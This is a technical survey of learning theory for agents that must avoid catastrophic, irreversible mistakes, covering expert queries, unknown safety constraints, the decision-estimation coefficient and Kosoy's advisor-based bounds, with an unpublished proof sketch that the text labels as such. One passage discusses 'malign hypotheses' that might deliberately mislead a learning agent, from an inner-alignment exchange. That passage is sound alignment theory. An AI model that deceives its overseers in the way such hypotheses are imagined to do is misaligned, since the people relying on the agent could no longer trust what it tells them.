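*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) uses the expert's confidence as that quantity. In each of T rounds, an adversary presents a situation, and the learner predicts which of K labels, or actions, is right, then decides whether to ask an expert. The expert's answer is random, with probabilities that depend on an unknown function from a known class. If the learner doesn't ask, it gets no feedback. Regret is the number of times the learner's prediction differs from the expert's noisy answer, minus the number of times the expert's most likely answer differs from that noisy answer.

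The margin of a situation is the probability of the expert's most likely answer minus the probability of the second most likely answer. If a driving instructor would brake 75% of the time and swerve the other 25%, the margin is 0.5.

Their algorithm fits a function to the expert's past answers and keeps track of all the functions that fit nearly as well. It asks the expert when these functions disagree enough to change which label ranks highest. With high probability, every prediction it makes without asking is therefore the expert's most likely answer, so it errs only on rounds in which it asks. Those errors count in their setting because the learner commits to a prediction before it hears the answer, but under delegation the expert would act on those rounds instead.

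For any ε, let T_ε be the number of rounds with a margin of at most ε. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

regret ≤ ε·T_ε + R/ε, and

questions ≤ T_ε + R·E/ε²,

where E is the eluder dimension and R is the error of the regression method that fits the function. R is about ln N for a finite class and d·ln T for linear functions with d features. The eluder dimension appears only in the limit on questions. A learner facing a class with a large eluder dimension can still have low regret, but it may have to ask all the time.

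For a linear class with ten features, a million rounds, and margins that are always above 0.5, the formula gives about 5,500 questions. If the margins can be as small as 0.1, it gives about 138,000. For a noisy version of the corridor with margins above 0.5, it gives a regret of about 14 but about 28,000 questions.

Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If an algorithm keeps its regret below a certain level in every problem with a given margin, then in some problem it must ask a number of questions at least proportional to the star number divided by the square of the margin. The upper and lower bounds are close only for classes whose star number is close to their eluder dimension, such as the corridor, although Sekhari and colleagues describe their results as tight. For the dial, the star number in the lower bound is 2, while the eluder dimension in the upper bound is 1,023.

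This learner has to ask often even though it is allowed to err, because it doesn't find out about its mistakes unless it asks. In the corridor, one mistake settles the matter. Here, if the learner assumes that every room is harmless and one of them isn't, it makes the same error every time it visits that room. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T functions for which any algorithm that asks fewer than √T questions has a regret of at least √T in some problem. For a million rounds, the class has 1,000 functions, and any learner that asks fewer than 1,000 questions has a regret of at least 1,000 in some problem.

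Fewer questions can be enough when situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution. The disagreement coefficient then replaces the eluder dimension in the upper bound.

In the second half of the paper, the learner's actions affect what it sees next. It goes through T episodes of H steps each, sees no rewards, and may ask the expert what to do in the state it has reached. The bounds have the same form, except that situations with small margins count only if they lie on the path that the expert's most likely choices would produce. For example, an expert who doesn't know how to get out of a ditch doesn't make the bound worse if the expert's most likely choices never lead into one.

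Asking the expert has an advantage over only watching. Sekhari and colleagues show that when the expert is noisy, a learner that only has recorded demonstrations can need exponentially many of them in H. In experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, their algorithm performed as well as learners that always ask, while asking far fewer questions. But the learner starts afresh after every episode, so it can recover from an error that an agent without resets could not.

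### Unknown constraints without an advisor

A learner without an advisor has to use feedback from its own actions to work out which actions are safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies this problem for learners whose actions have no lasting effects. The learner starts with a set of actions that it knows to be safe. In each round, an adversary presents a situation and the learner chooses an action. The learner then sees the loss of every action, but gets only a noisy reading of how close its own action came to violating the safety constraint, which is an unknown function from a known class. The learner must, with high probability, satisfy the constraint in every round. Its losses are compared with those of the best single action that is safe in every round.

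Their algorithm keeps the constraint functions that fit the readings so far and derives two sets of actions from them. The cautious set contains the actions safe under every remaining function, and the hopeful set contains those safe under at least one. A standard learning method recommends an action from the hopeful set, and the algorithm replaces it with one from the cautious set.

The regret bound depends on the eluder dimension of the constraint class and on a new quantity that measures the net loss from this replacement. In each round, this quantity is the extra loss from playing the cautious action minus a multiple of the remaining uncertainty about that action's safety. Playing the cautious action is therefore acceptable if it adds little loss or provides a lot of information, an idea similar to the information ratio.

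If the learner only has to keep the total violation small, it can play the hopeful recommendations directly, and a small eluder dimension is enough. This is no longer true if the learner may never violate the constraint. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which an unknown weighted sum of the action's d coordinates must not be positive, and the only action known to be safe sets every coordinate to 0. The eluder dimension is only about d·ln(1/ε), but the sum at that action is 0 whatever the weights are, so playing it reveals nothing about them and the learner can never play anything else.

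They prove that this kind of deadlock is a general obstacle, at least in the long run. Their theorem covers problems in which each action has a fixed, known loss and no unsafe action is better than the best safe one. If the average cost of replacement stays above zero under every replacement rule, then no algorithm that is safe in every round can drive its average regret to zero. Such a learner ends up with a set of fully understood actions, but none of them is good enough, and trying them gives no information about whether any action outside the set is safe.

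An advisor can resolve this by acting outside that set. Without one, the learner has to learn enough about the constraint from the initial safe set. For a linear constraint with limit b, Sridharan and Yoo assume that every action within distance b of zero is safe, so the learner can vary its actions in all directions and measure the weights. The regret is then of order (d/b)·√T, up to logarithms. The best earlier result for this setting was of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

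### Bounds without the eluder dimension

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025, revised 2026) obtains regret of order √T, up to logarithms, from a bound that does not involve the eluder dimension. Situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner sees only the reward and cost of the action it takes. It knows one safe action and that action's cost, c₀. In every situation, the expected cost of the action it chooses must be at most τ, a threshold greater than c₀.

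The constraint applies to the expected cost, averaged over the probabilities the learner assigns to its actions. With τ = 0.5 and a safe action of cost 0, the learner may take an action of cost 1 half the time. It avoids the deadlock because it can always try an unknown action with some probability and take the safe one otherwise. This may be reasonable for the paper's example, a clinical trial that limits each patient's risk of a side effect. For traps, τ would have to be far below 1/T to keep the total risk small over T rounds. The bound contains a term divided by τ − c₀. With costs that range up to 1, that term would then exceed T and the bound would guarantee nothing.

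The other main assumption is that the class of cost functions is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. The class must also have a small covering entropy, which is the logarithm of its covering number. Hu and colleagues show that a small covering entropy alone isn't enough. Their counterexample is the corridor again. In each of M situations, the risky action has reward 1 and cost 0, except that its cost may be 1 in one of them. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and τ is 0.5. Until the learner has tried the risky action in a situation, it can't choose that action there with a probability above a half. If no situation is dangerous, its regret is at least min(T, M)/8 with a probability of at least 1−4δ, where δ is the permitted chance of violating the constraint. With a million rounds and a million situations, the covering entropy is about 13.8 and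 the regret is at least 125,000. A learner with a safe fallback and no advisor therefore gives up reward to get the safety that the other learners got by asking questions.

Convexity excludes the corridor because a convex class must contain every weighted average of the single-point functions. This larger class has covering entropy of order M at fine scales, which violates the other assumption. Hu and colleagues also prove that under both assumptions, the eluder dimension of the cost class is small, at most a power of a logarithm, so their theorem doesn't extend safe learning to cost classes with a large eluder dimension, despite the paper's title.

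The new regret bound is an improvement for rewards. The reward class doesn't have to be convex, and its eluder dimension can be large. In one of the paper's examples, the eluder dimension of the rewards grows as T^(1/4). Ignoring logarithms, an earlier bound by Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett is then of order T^(5/8), while the new one is of order √T. The learner can tolerate being wrong about rewards, because a poor action loses at most one unit of reward and the learner sees the result.

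## The decision-estimation coefficient and its lower bounds

An upper bound on regret in terms of the eluder dimension shows that a small dimension is enough for learning, but not that it is necessary. Suppose we add a display button to the panel with 1,000 buttons of which at most one pays. The display button pays nothing but shows the number of the paying button, or 0 if there is none. The rewards are no easier to predict than before, so the eluder dimension is still 1,000, but an agent that presses the display button knows everything it needs after one step. Showing that a measure captures the difficulty of a class also requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every agent does badly when the measure is large.

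Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* that nobody had shown any of the existing conditions, including the eluder dimension, to be necessary. They introduced the decision-estimation coefficient to provide both upper and lower bounds. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), an algorithm can also use the coefficient to determine how much to explore.

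### A game against nature

In their setting, a learner makes one decision in each of T rounds. A decision can be a single action or a policy for a whole episode. The learner then sees a reward between 0 and 1, and possibly other observations. A model gives the probabilities of all outcomes for every decision, and the model class contains the true model. The outcome of a round depends only on the decision made in that round.

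The coefficient is the value of a game. Fix a guess G about the true model. The learner chooses a probability distribution p over decisions, and an opponent called nature then chooses a model M from the class. Nature's score is the learner's expected regret under M, minus a penalty for how easily the learner could tell M from G:

DEC_κ(G) = min over p, max over M, of the average over π drawn from p of [ regret of π under M − κ · D²(M(π), G(π)) ].

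D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the outcomes that M and G predict for the decision π. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if no outcome is possible under both. Telling two models apart takes roughly 1/D² observations. κ is how much regret the learner will accept to get one unit of information. The coefficient of the class, DEC_κ, is the largest value over all guesses. If it is small, then under any model where the learner does badly, it also quickly gets evidence against the guess.

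### Two buttons with unknown chances

Suppose two buttons each pay 1 with an unknown probability, and the guess is that both pay half the time. By symmetry, the learner's best choice is to press each button half the time. Nature's best reply is to raise one button's probability by some amount Δ and lower the other's by the same amount. The learner then loses 2Δ on half its presses, or Δ on average. For small Δ, the squared Hellinger distance is about Δ² for either button. Nature's score is therefore

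Δ − κΔ²,

which is highest at Δ = 1/(2κ), where it equals 1/(4κ). With κ = 100, nature chooses probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5% and scores 0.0025. If it chose 55% and 45%, the learner would lose ten times as much per press, but the difference would be so easy to notice that the score would be about −0.2.

Other guesses can give higher values. Foster and colleagues prove that with n buttons the coefficient is at most n/κ, which is 2/κ here, and that it is at least a constant times n/κ when κ is large enough. They prove the upper limit with a strategy that presses each button with probability 1/(m + 2κ·gap), where the gap is the best guessed payoff minus the button's guessed payoff, and m is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the guess is that A pays 60% of the time and B 50%, then with κ = 100 the learner presses B about 5% of the time.

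The coefficient also depends on whether there is a display button. Without one, if the guess is that none of the 1,000 buttons pays, the learner can do no better than press them all equally often. Nature's score is then about 1 − κ/500, which stays positive until κ reaches about 500. With the display, the learner can press it with probability 1/(2κ) and otherwise press the button that is best under the guess. The evidence from the display then cancels the regret under any rival model. For any guess in the class, the coefficient is at most 1/(2κ), however many buttons there are.

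### Bounds in both directions

The upper bound comes from an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round, it estimates the model from the data so far, uses the estimate as the guess in the game, and draws a decision from the learner's best distribution. The proof takes only a few lines. Add and subtract κ times the distance between the estimate and the true model. Regret minus this penalty is at most DEC_κ, because the true model is one of those nature could have chosen. Summing over the rounds gives

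total regret ≤ T · DEC_κ + κ · (total estimation error).

For a finite class of N models, a standard estimator keeps the expected total error below ln N, however long the run lasts. The coefficient is at most 2/κ, so with 100 candidate pairs of probabilities for the two buttons and a run of 10,000 rounds, setting κ = 66 limits expected regret to about 607.

The lower bound depends on the decisions that an algorithm would make on average if a guess were true. For any algorithm and any guess, the definition of the coefficient implies that there is a model under which those decisions have a regret of at least DEC_κ plus κ times the distance from the guess. If T rounds are too few to tell this model from the guess, the algorithm behaves nearly the same under both, so it incurs that regret when the model is true. Exploring enough to tell them apart also loses reward.

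The bounds of 2021 did not quite match, partly because the lower one considered only models close to the guess in a particular sense. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed this restriction by replacing the penalty with a hard limit. In their version, nature may choose only models whose average squared distance from the guess is at most ε². Up to logarithmic factors and under mild conditions, the best achievable regret in the worst case lies between

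T · DEC(ε = √(1/T)) and T · DEC(ε = √(ln N / T)).

For the two buttons, the constrained coefficient is of order ε, so the limits are of order √T and √(T·ln N). Ignoring constants, these are 100 and 215 when T = 10,000 and N = 100.

Many earlier hardness results follow from the lower bound, including the result that learning a single ReLU takes exponentially many samples. Foster and colleagues also show that a small eluder dimension implies a small coefficient. The converse is false, and the display button is a counterexample.

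### The cost of estimating the model

The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about ln N in the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret. This factor comes from estimating the model and appears only in the upper bound. For an infinite class, the logarithm of a covering number again replaces ln N, and with d unknown parameters it is about d log T.

Neither bound is tight for every problem. In an ordinary bandit problem with n actions, the best achievable regret is of order √(nT), which matches the lower bound. In a linear bandit with d features, it is of order d√T, which matches the upper bound, while the coefficient gives a lower bound of only √(dT). With ten features and 10,000 rounds, √(dT) is about 316 and d√T is 1,000. The proof of the lower bound compares the guess with one alternative at a time, so it doesn't account for the difficulty of choosing among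 many alternatives.

In *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) added a second measure of this difficulty, the fractional covering number. Suppose the learner must pick a decision at random before seeing any data, and sets the probabilities to maximize its worst-case chance of landing within Δ of the optimum. The fractional covering number is 1 divided by that chance. For the panel with 1,000 buttons, it is 1,000, because the learner can do no better than give every button the same chance.

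Let K be the number of rounds the coefficient shows are necessary, and let L be the logarithm of the fractional covering number. Chen and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least about max(K, L) rounds if each observation carries limited information. If the class is also convex, about K·L rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors and under a further regularity condition. For example, if K and L are both 1,000, the true number is between about a thousand and a million. That gap is still large, but L can be far smaller than the logarithm of the ordinary covering number, which it replaces. When rewards are a concave function of d coordinates, that logarithm grows exponentially with d, while L grows only about linearly.

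The result is less useful for the finite lists in Kosoy's theorem. A list of two or more different models is never convex, because it leaves out their mixtures, so the upper bound uses the value of K for the class with all mixtures added, which can be much larger. Chen and colleagues cite a class of partially observable environments for which no upper bound can be polynomial in the original K and the logarithm of the number of decisions.

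Other work has found limits to what the coefficient can characterise. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) describes two classes that have the same coefficient at the scale the upper bound uses, but only one is learnable. This happens when the noise in the rewards can have any distribution, because estimating that distribution is then hopeless and the limit on nature's choice excludes nothing. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that no combinatorial dimension can fully determine which bandit classes are learnable. The fractional covering number determines this for rewards with Gaussian noise, but it is not a combinatorial dimension because it is defined by optimising over all probability distributions over decisions. On its own, it also leaves an exponential gap between the upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds.

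### What counts as a round

Applying the coefficient to the panel with one fatal button requires deciding what a round is. Suppose first that each round is an episode of many presses on a fresh copy of the same panel. A fatal press then loses only the rest of that round, and from the next round on, the learner knows which button is safe. The game's value is zero when κ is above about 0.86, because the first episode always reveals which panel it is. The trap does no lasting harm, and the theory correctly classifies the problem as very easy.

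Making every press a round instead would violate the theory's assumption that a round's outcome depends only on the decision in that round, because on a dead panel the outcome depends on an earlier press. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) notes that the coefficient weighs loss against estimation error without a continuation term, which would account for the later consequences of a decision. Where such a term matters, it has to be bounded separately, and it matters for a trap because nearly all of the loss comes from later consequences.

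The last option treats the agent's whole life as a single round, in which the decision is a policy for everything it will ever do. This represents the trap correctly, but T = 1, so the agent cannot learn from one round to the next. Without an advisor, every policy loses about half the maximum reward on one of the two panels.

If the agent may delegate, the policy "delegate once, then copy the advisor" does almost perfectly on both panels, so the coefficient is close to zero for every κ. This adds nothing to what was already known, because with one round and κ = 0, the game is to find a policy with low regret under every model, which is the problem the coefficient was meant to simplify. All the learning happens within the policy, and the coefficient does not measure it.

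The lower bounds on regret therefore don't settle how hard it is to learn with traps and an advisor, and they don't replace the bounds on the number of questions.

### Models that leave some things open

All these upper bounds assume realizability. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens this assumption by letting a model assign each action a set of possible outcome distributions instead of a single one. For example, a household robot's model could give fixed probabilities for how objects move but allow a range of behaviour for the people in the house. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A model is true if nature always picks from its sets. Several models can be true at once, and the class needs to contain at least one of them.

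Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the reward that a true model guarantees. Suppose that under one model, button A gives a reward of 1 between 70% and 90% of the time, and button B does so between 20% and 100% of the time. The best guarantee is 0.7 per press, from always pressing A. An agent that averages 0.7 has no regret under this model, even if B would have given the reward every time. If another true model guarantees 0.8, the agent must average about 0.8 to have low regret on the whole class. Appel and Kosoy avoid comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight because earlier work found problems of this kind in which regret by that measure must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

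Their version, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, treats a guess as indistinguishable from a model if the guess lies inside the model's sets. It also relaxes the hard limit on nature's choice. Nature can spread a total weight of at most 1 over several models, and only the weighted sum of their squared distances has to stay within ε². A model at twice the permitted squared distance can still receive a weight of 1/2, and half of its regret then counts.

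The estimator has to avoid being too optimistic as well as being inaccurate. Suppose a true model guarantees that a button pays at least 0.7, and the button pays 0.8. An estimator that keeps predicting 0.9 is too optimistic, even though it never contradicts the model. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that wins money if it is true and the market's predictions are far from its sets, and one extra bettor wins if the predictions are too optimistic. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can end up with more than that total, which limits both kinds of error. For N hypotheses, the total inaccuracy is at most about ln N, as in the ordinary theory, and the total optimism is of order √T. For infinite classes with finitely many possible observations, a covering number replaces N.

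The resulting upper bound on regret is about 2T times the fuzzy coefficient, plus the total optimism. The lower bound is weaker than in the ordinary theory. For example, if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to √ε, the best achievable regret is between about √T and T^(3/4), or roughly 1,000 to 32,000 for a million rounds. The two bounds together still determine which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. The algorithm achieves this growth rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimation errors also grow more slowly than T. No algorithm can achieve it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

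Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two cases. The first is a robust version of the linear bandit. Their bound grows linearly with the dimension of the class, while an earlier bound by Kosoy grew with its square. The second is episodic reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, where nature can choose among several distributions at each transition. With S states, |A| actions and episodes of h steps, their regret bound over T episodes is of order h·√(S³·|A|·T), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T.

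Neither case includes delegation, and in the second, the agent starts afresh after every episode. If nature can respond to the past, a dead panel can be described with one press per round, because nature can give no reward after the press that destroys the panel. But a model is then true only if it allows every button to give no reward, and such a model guarantees only a reward of 0. An agent that destroys its panel on the first press therefore has no regret.

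## Carrying dimension bounds into environments with traps

Kosoy proved a bound for agents with an advisor that depends on the number of hypotheses, and a bound for environments without traps that depends on dimensions of the hypothesis class. In a 2019 exchange with a reader, Kosoy was "pretty sure" that the two could be combined. The advisor guarantee would then scale with the RVO dimension, which counts surprises, and the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, which describes how fast covering numbers grow. Both dimensions can stay small even when there are many hypotheses and states. The reader had asked whether the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the human take it there. It doesn't, because its hypotheses let it generalise between states.

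Kosoy also thought that the entropy of the prior could replace the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, but had no proof. An example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows that entropy could not replace both dimensions. An agent has to guess a password of 20 binary digits and starts again after every wrong attempt. Its initial uncertainty is only 13.9 nats, but it needs about half a million attempts on average, so a bound for this class has to depend on how many times the agent can be surprised.

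The conjecture seems to have no published proof. The 2023 agenda still lists traps among its key problems and says it is unclear how to talk about learning rates when they are present. Kosoy's later papers listed in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cover imprecise bandits (2025) and ambiguous online learning (2026) instead. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) has a dimension-based guarantee, but assumes the agent knows a simple class of policies that contains some reasonable ones.

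Four parts of Kosoy's proofs are obstacles to combining them. Each has a natural fix, and together the fixes suggest a bound. The analysis below follows this approach and is not a published theorem.

### Turning surprises into questions

In the proof for environments without traps, the agent loses reward when it is surprised, and the amount depends on τ, the gap between the worst state and the best. In an environment with a trap, τ is infinite.

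The natural fix is for the agent to delegate whenever the hypotheses that still fit the data disagree about whether its intended action is safe. The advisor then acts in the agent's place and, by assumption, takes only safe actions. However, the agent may delegate far more often than a less careful learner would make mistakes.

Delegation alone does not make τ finite, because a dead panel is still a possible state. Kosoy pointed out that the strong no-trap condition behind the dimension bound would become a stronger condition on the advisor, requiring that its actions never lower long-term value, even through bad luck. A surgeon who always performs the best available operation is sane by the 2019 definition, but would fail this condition if the operation sometimes went wrong.

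Kosoy's finite proof suggests a way around this. It divides the run into stretches of T steps and treats the rewards within a stretch separately from the value of the state at its end. Within a stretch, an error can lose the agent at most T units, whether or not it leads to a trap. Kosoy also proves that if every action is safe, the agent loses at most about 2t units on average from the state at the end of a stretch, however many actions the stretch contains. Here t measures the loss from a recoverable error. The agent learns more slowly under this approach because it may incur the end-of-stretch loss once per stretch.

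### Advisors who are almost the same

Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it. Two advisors can behave almost identically and still differ in which actions they might take. Suppose that under one hypothesis, button B is harmless and the advisor presses it once in a million steps. Under another, B kills once in a million presses and the advisor never presses it. The predictions of the two hypotheses differ by at most about one in a million, so they can count as one hypothesis in a covering number at a scale of 0.001. Telling them apart by watching the advisor would take about a million questions.

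One repair is to assume a minimum probability for every action the advisor ever takes. If that minimum is 0.05, two advisors who disagree about whether an action is ever acceptable differ by at least 0.05, and a sufficiently fine cover separates them. This assumption excludes the soft maximisers in Kosoy's 2017 essay, who take every action with some probability, however small. If an action's probability varies continuously with an unknown parameter, it also can't jump from 0 to 0.05, so every hypothesis in an unbroken range of the parameter has to permit the same actions, and the agent would have nothing to learn about safety within that range.

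A less demanding approach is to build the minimum probability into the agent's own test. Under every hypothesis, a sane advisor takes some long-term optimal action with probability above ε, so the agent can restrict its plans to such actions. It then acts on its own only if, under every surviving hypothesis, the advisor would take the intended action with probability at least ε/2. Whenever the agent delegates, two surviving hypotheses differ by more than ε/2 in the probability they assign to an advisor action, so the advisor's choice helps distinguish them. In the example above, the agent never presses B on its own, and it doesn't need to, because a sane advisor takes some other optimal action more often.

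This test also allows for an advisor who makes rare mistakes. Kosoy has said that the finite theorem extends easily to advisors whose chance of an unsafe action is far below ε. But the advisor can still make those mistakes during delegations. An advisor who makes a fatal choice once in ten million actions adds a risk of about 1% over 100,000 questions.

### Dropping hypotheses without a threshold

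Applying the discard threshold η to a continuous class would immediately remove every hypothesis, so the natural replacement is a confidence set like the one in the eluder bounds. Its margin β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true hypothesis stays in the set for the whole run.

The risk of discarding the true hypothesis is then δ, instead of the ηN in the finite proof. But the class must have reasonably small covers, and the agent has to check its intended action against infinitely many hypotheses, which may be hard to compute. With a set based on squared errors, the agent can need about 1/ε² questions to rule out a rival hypothesis, although about 1/ε are enough when the rival assigns zero probability to an action that the advisor takes with probability ε.

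Kosoy also sketched a method that keeps a threshold, replying to an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in the discussion below the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In Christiano's example, the number of questions grows in inverse proportion to the prior probability of the truth. The sketch assumes that the truth has a prior probability of at least some known δ₀, and that the malign hypotheses, which might deliberately mislead the agent, have a total probability of at most μ. The agent has to predict one of two actions, and it asks unless one prediction leads by more than μ or no surviving hypothesis supports the other.

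At first, each question removes about half of the remaining probability. After about log(1/μ) questions, so little remains that the agent can count on removing only one hypothesis per question, which takes about μ/δ₀ more questions. With μ = 0.01 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁶, that is roughly 10,000 questions, compared with up to a million in Christiano's example. Christiano accepted this bound for deterministic humans but expected it to depend on (μ/δ₀)² for random ones. In a continuous class, δ₀ is zero and the bound is infinite.

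Confidence sets also make it hard to use the entropy of the prior. The agent would have to give improbable hypotheses a wider margin to avoid dropping one that is true. False improbable hypotheses would then also stay in the set longer, and the agent would ask the advisor more questions.

### Planning without drawing the truth

Kosoy's proof for finite hypothesis classes divides by the probability that the agent draws the true hypothesis, which is at least η. In a continuous class that probability is zero, so the bound becomes infinite.

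The eluder bounds don't require this step. For posterior sampling, however, their guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so the agent may still do badly under some hypotheses.

An optimistic agent avoids that weakness. At the start of each stretch, it follows the hypothesis in the confidence set whose plan has the highest predicted reward over the next T steps. As long as the set contains the true hypothesis, the agent can fall short only if it delegates or if its predictions for the stretch are wrong, and the dimension limits how often they can be badly wrong. Finding the most optimistic hypothesis requires another search over an infinite set.

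### The bound that results

Let K be the number of questions. With probability at least 1−δ, the agent never takes an unsafe action on its own, whichever hypothesis is true. For long horizons, the repairs suggest that its regret is at most

C · [ δ + t/T + T · D_loc · √((D_MB + 1) · D_RVO · (1−γ) · ln(1/(1−γ))) + (1−γ) · T · K ].

The square-root term is Kosoy's bound for environments without traps, with T in place of τ. The last term comes from counting any stretch that contains a question as a total loss, as in the finite proof.

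K is limited because two surviving hypotheses differ by more than ε/2 about the advisor at every delegation. Osband and Van Roy's method for counting such disagreements gives

K ≤ D_adv · (16β/ε² + T),

ignoring constants. D_adv is the eluder dimension of the class of advisor policies at scale ε/2. The extra T allows for an agent that updates its confidence set only between stretches.

If T grows in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4), the regret shrinks as (1−γ)^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. This is the rate in Kosoy's finite theorem, but the bound no longer depends on N. Without traps the rate is (1−γ)^(1/2), and the difference comes from dividing the run into stretches.

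Suppose a class has one unknown number, so that D_MB = 1, and that D_loc = 2, D_RVO = D_adv = 20, t = 9, ε = 0.1, β = 12 and δ = 0.01. With T = 180, the regret bound falls to about 0.11·C at an effective horizon of 5×10¹⁰ steps, or about 1,600 years at one step per second. The agent asks at most about 390,000 questions. For a finite list of 100 hypotheses, Kosoy's corollary gave a bound of 0.1·C only at 6.9×10¹⁸ steps, with up to 12 billion delegations. The constants in the two bounds may differ, so only the orders of magnitude are worth comparing.

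### One unknown number can still be too much

In a variant of the earlier example, where a machine breaks at an unknown dial setting θ, the environment sets the dial on each step. The agent can leave the machine idle for a reward of 0.5 or run it. Running it gives a reward of 1 if the dial is below θ and destroys the machine otherwise.

Below the limit, running is the only optimal action, so a sane advisor with ε = 0.1 must run the machine more than one time in ten. At or above the limit, the advisor must never run it. The advisor's behaviour therefore jumps at the limit θ, and D_adv is again the number of settings. If the dial has 1,000 settings, rises one notch at a time and has its limit near the top, the agent may need about ten questions at each notch, or 10,000 in total. With a continuous range of settings, D_adv is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, even though the class has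 only one unknown number.

The definition of a sane advisor forces this jump wherever the only optimal action turns directly into a fatal one. Suppose instead that there is a warning zone of width w below the limit, where running is still safe but the machine slows down and earns less than it would by idling. The advisor no longer has to run it there, so the probability of running can fall gradually, say from 0.2 to 0. If the advisor still runs the machine 20% of the time at some setting, the limit must be at least w further on. The agent can then move up the dial in steps of roughly w, so D_adv is at most proportional to 1/w, however finely the dial is divided.

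A small dimension therefore depends on advisors who become hesitant before an action becomes dangerous, and on an environment where they can do so without giving up the only optimal action. Kosoy's theorems also cover only finite state spaces, and in the 2019 exchange Kosoy described the right assumptions for infinite ones as an open problem.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a related difficulty for agents without an advisor. Such an agent could start with actions it knows to be safe and explore them to discover other safe actions. But Kosoy notes that with a rich prior, it can identify new safe actions only approximately.

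### The step that still needs a proof

The term t/T is the least secure part of the sketch. A finite list of hypotheses always has a largest t, but a continuous class may not. Suppose pressing the wrong button switches off a panel, which then comes back on with an unknown probability r at each step. The agent can recover from the mistake after losing about 1/r units of reward if r is above zero, but the panel is a trap if r is zero. As r approaches zero, t grows without limit, and the bound fails for the class as a whole.

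Kosoy's definition allows a sane advisor to press the wrong button whenever r is above zero, even if the panel takes a trillion steps to recover. For an agent with a horizon of a million steps, such a slow recovery is as bad as a trap. Assuming that r is either zero or at least 0.01 would exclude these cases, because t would be about 100 or less whenever recovery is possible. But this would restrict the class to environments with a clear gap between fatal and recoverable mistakes.

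A more natural definition would call an action safe if it loses at most some fixed amount at the agent's actual horizon. But Kosoy's limit of about 2t per stretch relies on safe actions leaving the limiting score unchanged on average. If each action could instead lose up to t units, a stretch of T actions could lose T·t, and the term t/T would become t, a useless bound on regret once t is 1 or more. A proof for general continuous classes would have to show that these smaller losses do not accumulate, or find a condition on the advisor that keeps them from accumulating.

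## Learnable advisor policies and similarity between situations

Kosoy's agent and the modified agent sketched in the previous section both need hypotheses about how their environment works. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, describes an agent that needs no such hypotheses, even about what its actions do. Instead, the agent has a class of policies that contains the advisor's policy, and a way to measure how similar two situations are. The class can be infinite.

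On each of T steps, the agent sees an input, which consists of n numbers that describe its situation. It then acts or asks the advisor, whose fixed policy always gives the same action for the same input. The payoff is again the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent learns only from the advisor's answers and never observes the payoff, because in practice one finds out only whether a catastrophe happened.

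### When old advice still applies

The central assumption, local generalization, is that advice for a similar situation is nearly as good as advice for the current one. Let π be the advisor's policy, and let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a for input x. There must be a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

If L = 2 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, an agent that copies the advice from one to the other adds at most two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe on that step. The condition covers only actions that the advisor takes at some input, so an action that the advisor never takes can be certain to cause catastrophe.

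The machine that breaks at an unknown dial setting shows what the assumption excludes. Suppose the advisor runs the machine right up to the limit and leaves it idle beyond. Copying the advice from a setting just below the limit to one just above it destroys the machine, however close the two settings are, so no value of L is large enough. But if the advisor stops running the machine 0.1 below the limit, copying the advice destroys the machine only when the two settings are more than 0.1 apart, so L = 10 is enough. The environment needs no warning zone, unlike in the previous section, because the agent only has to match the advisor, who can be as cautious as they like.

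An input can be any numerical encoding of the situation. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only the size would violate the assumption, while a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to find out how far the current input is from the nearest one in a given set of past inputs. It doesn't need to know the encoding or L.

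### Too many sections to ask about

Similarity between situations isn't enough by itself to guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the advisor never would. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

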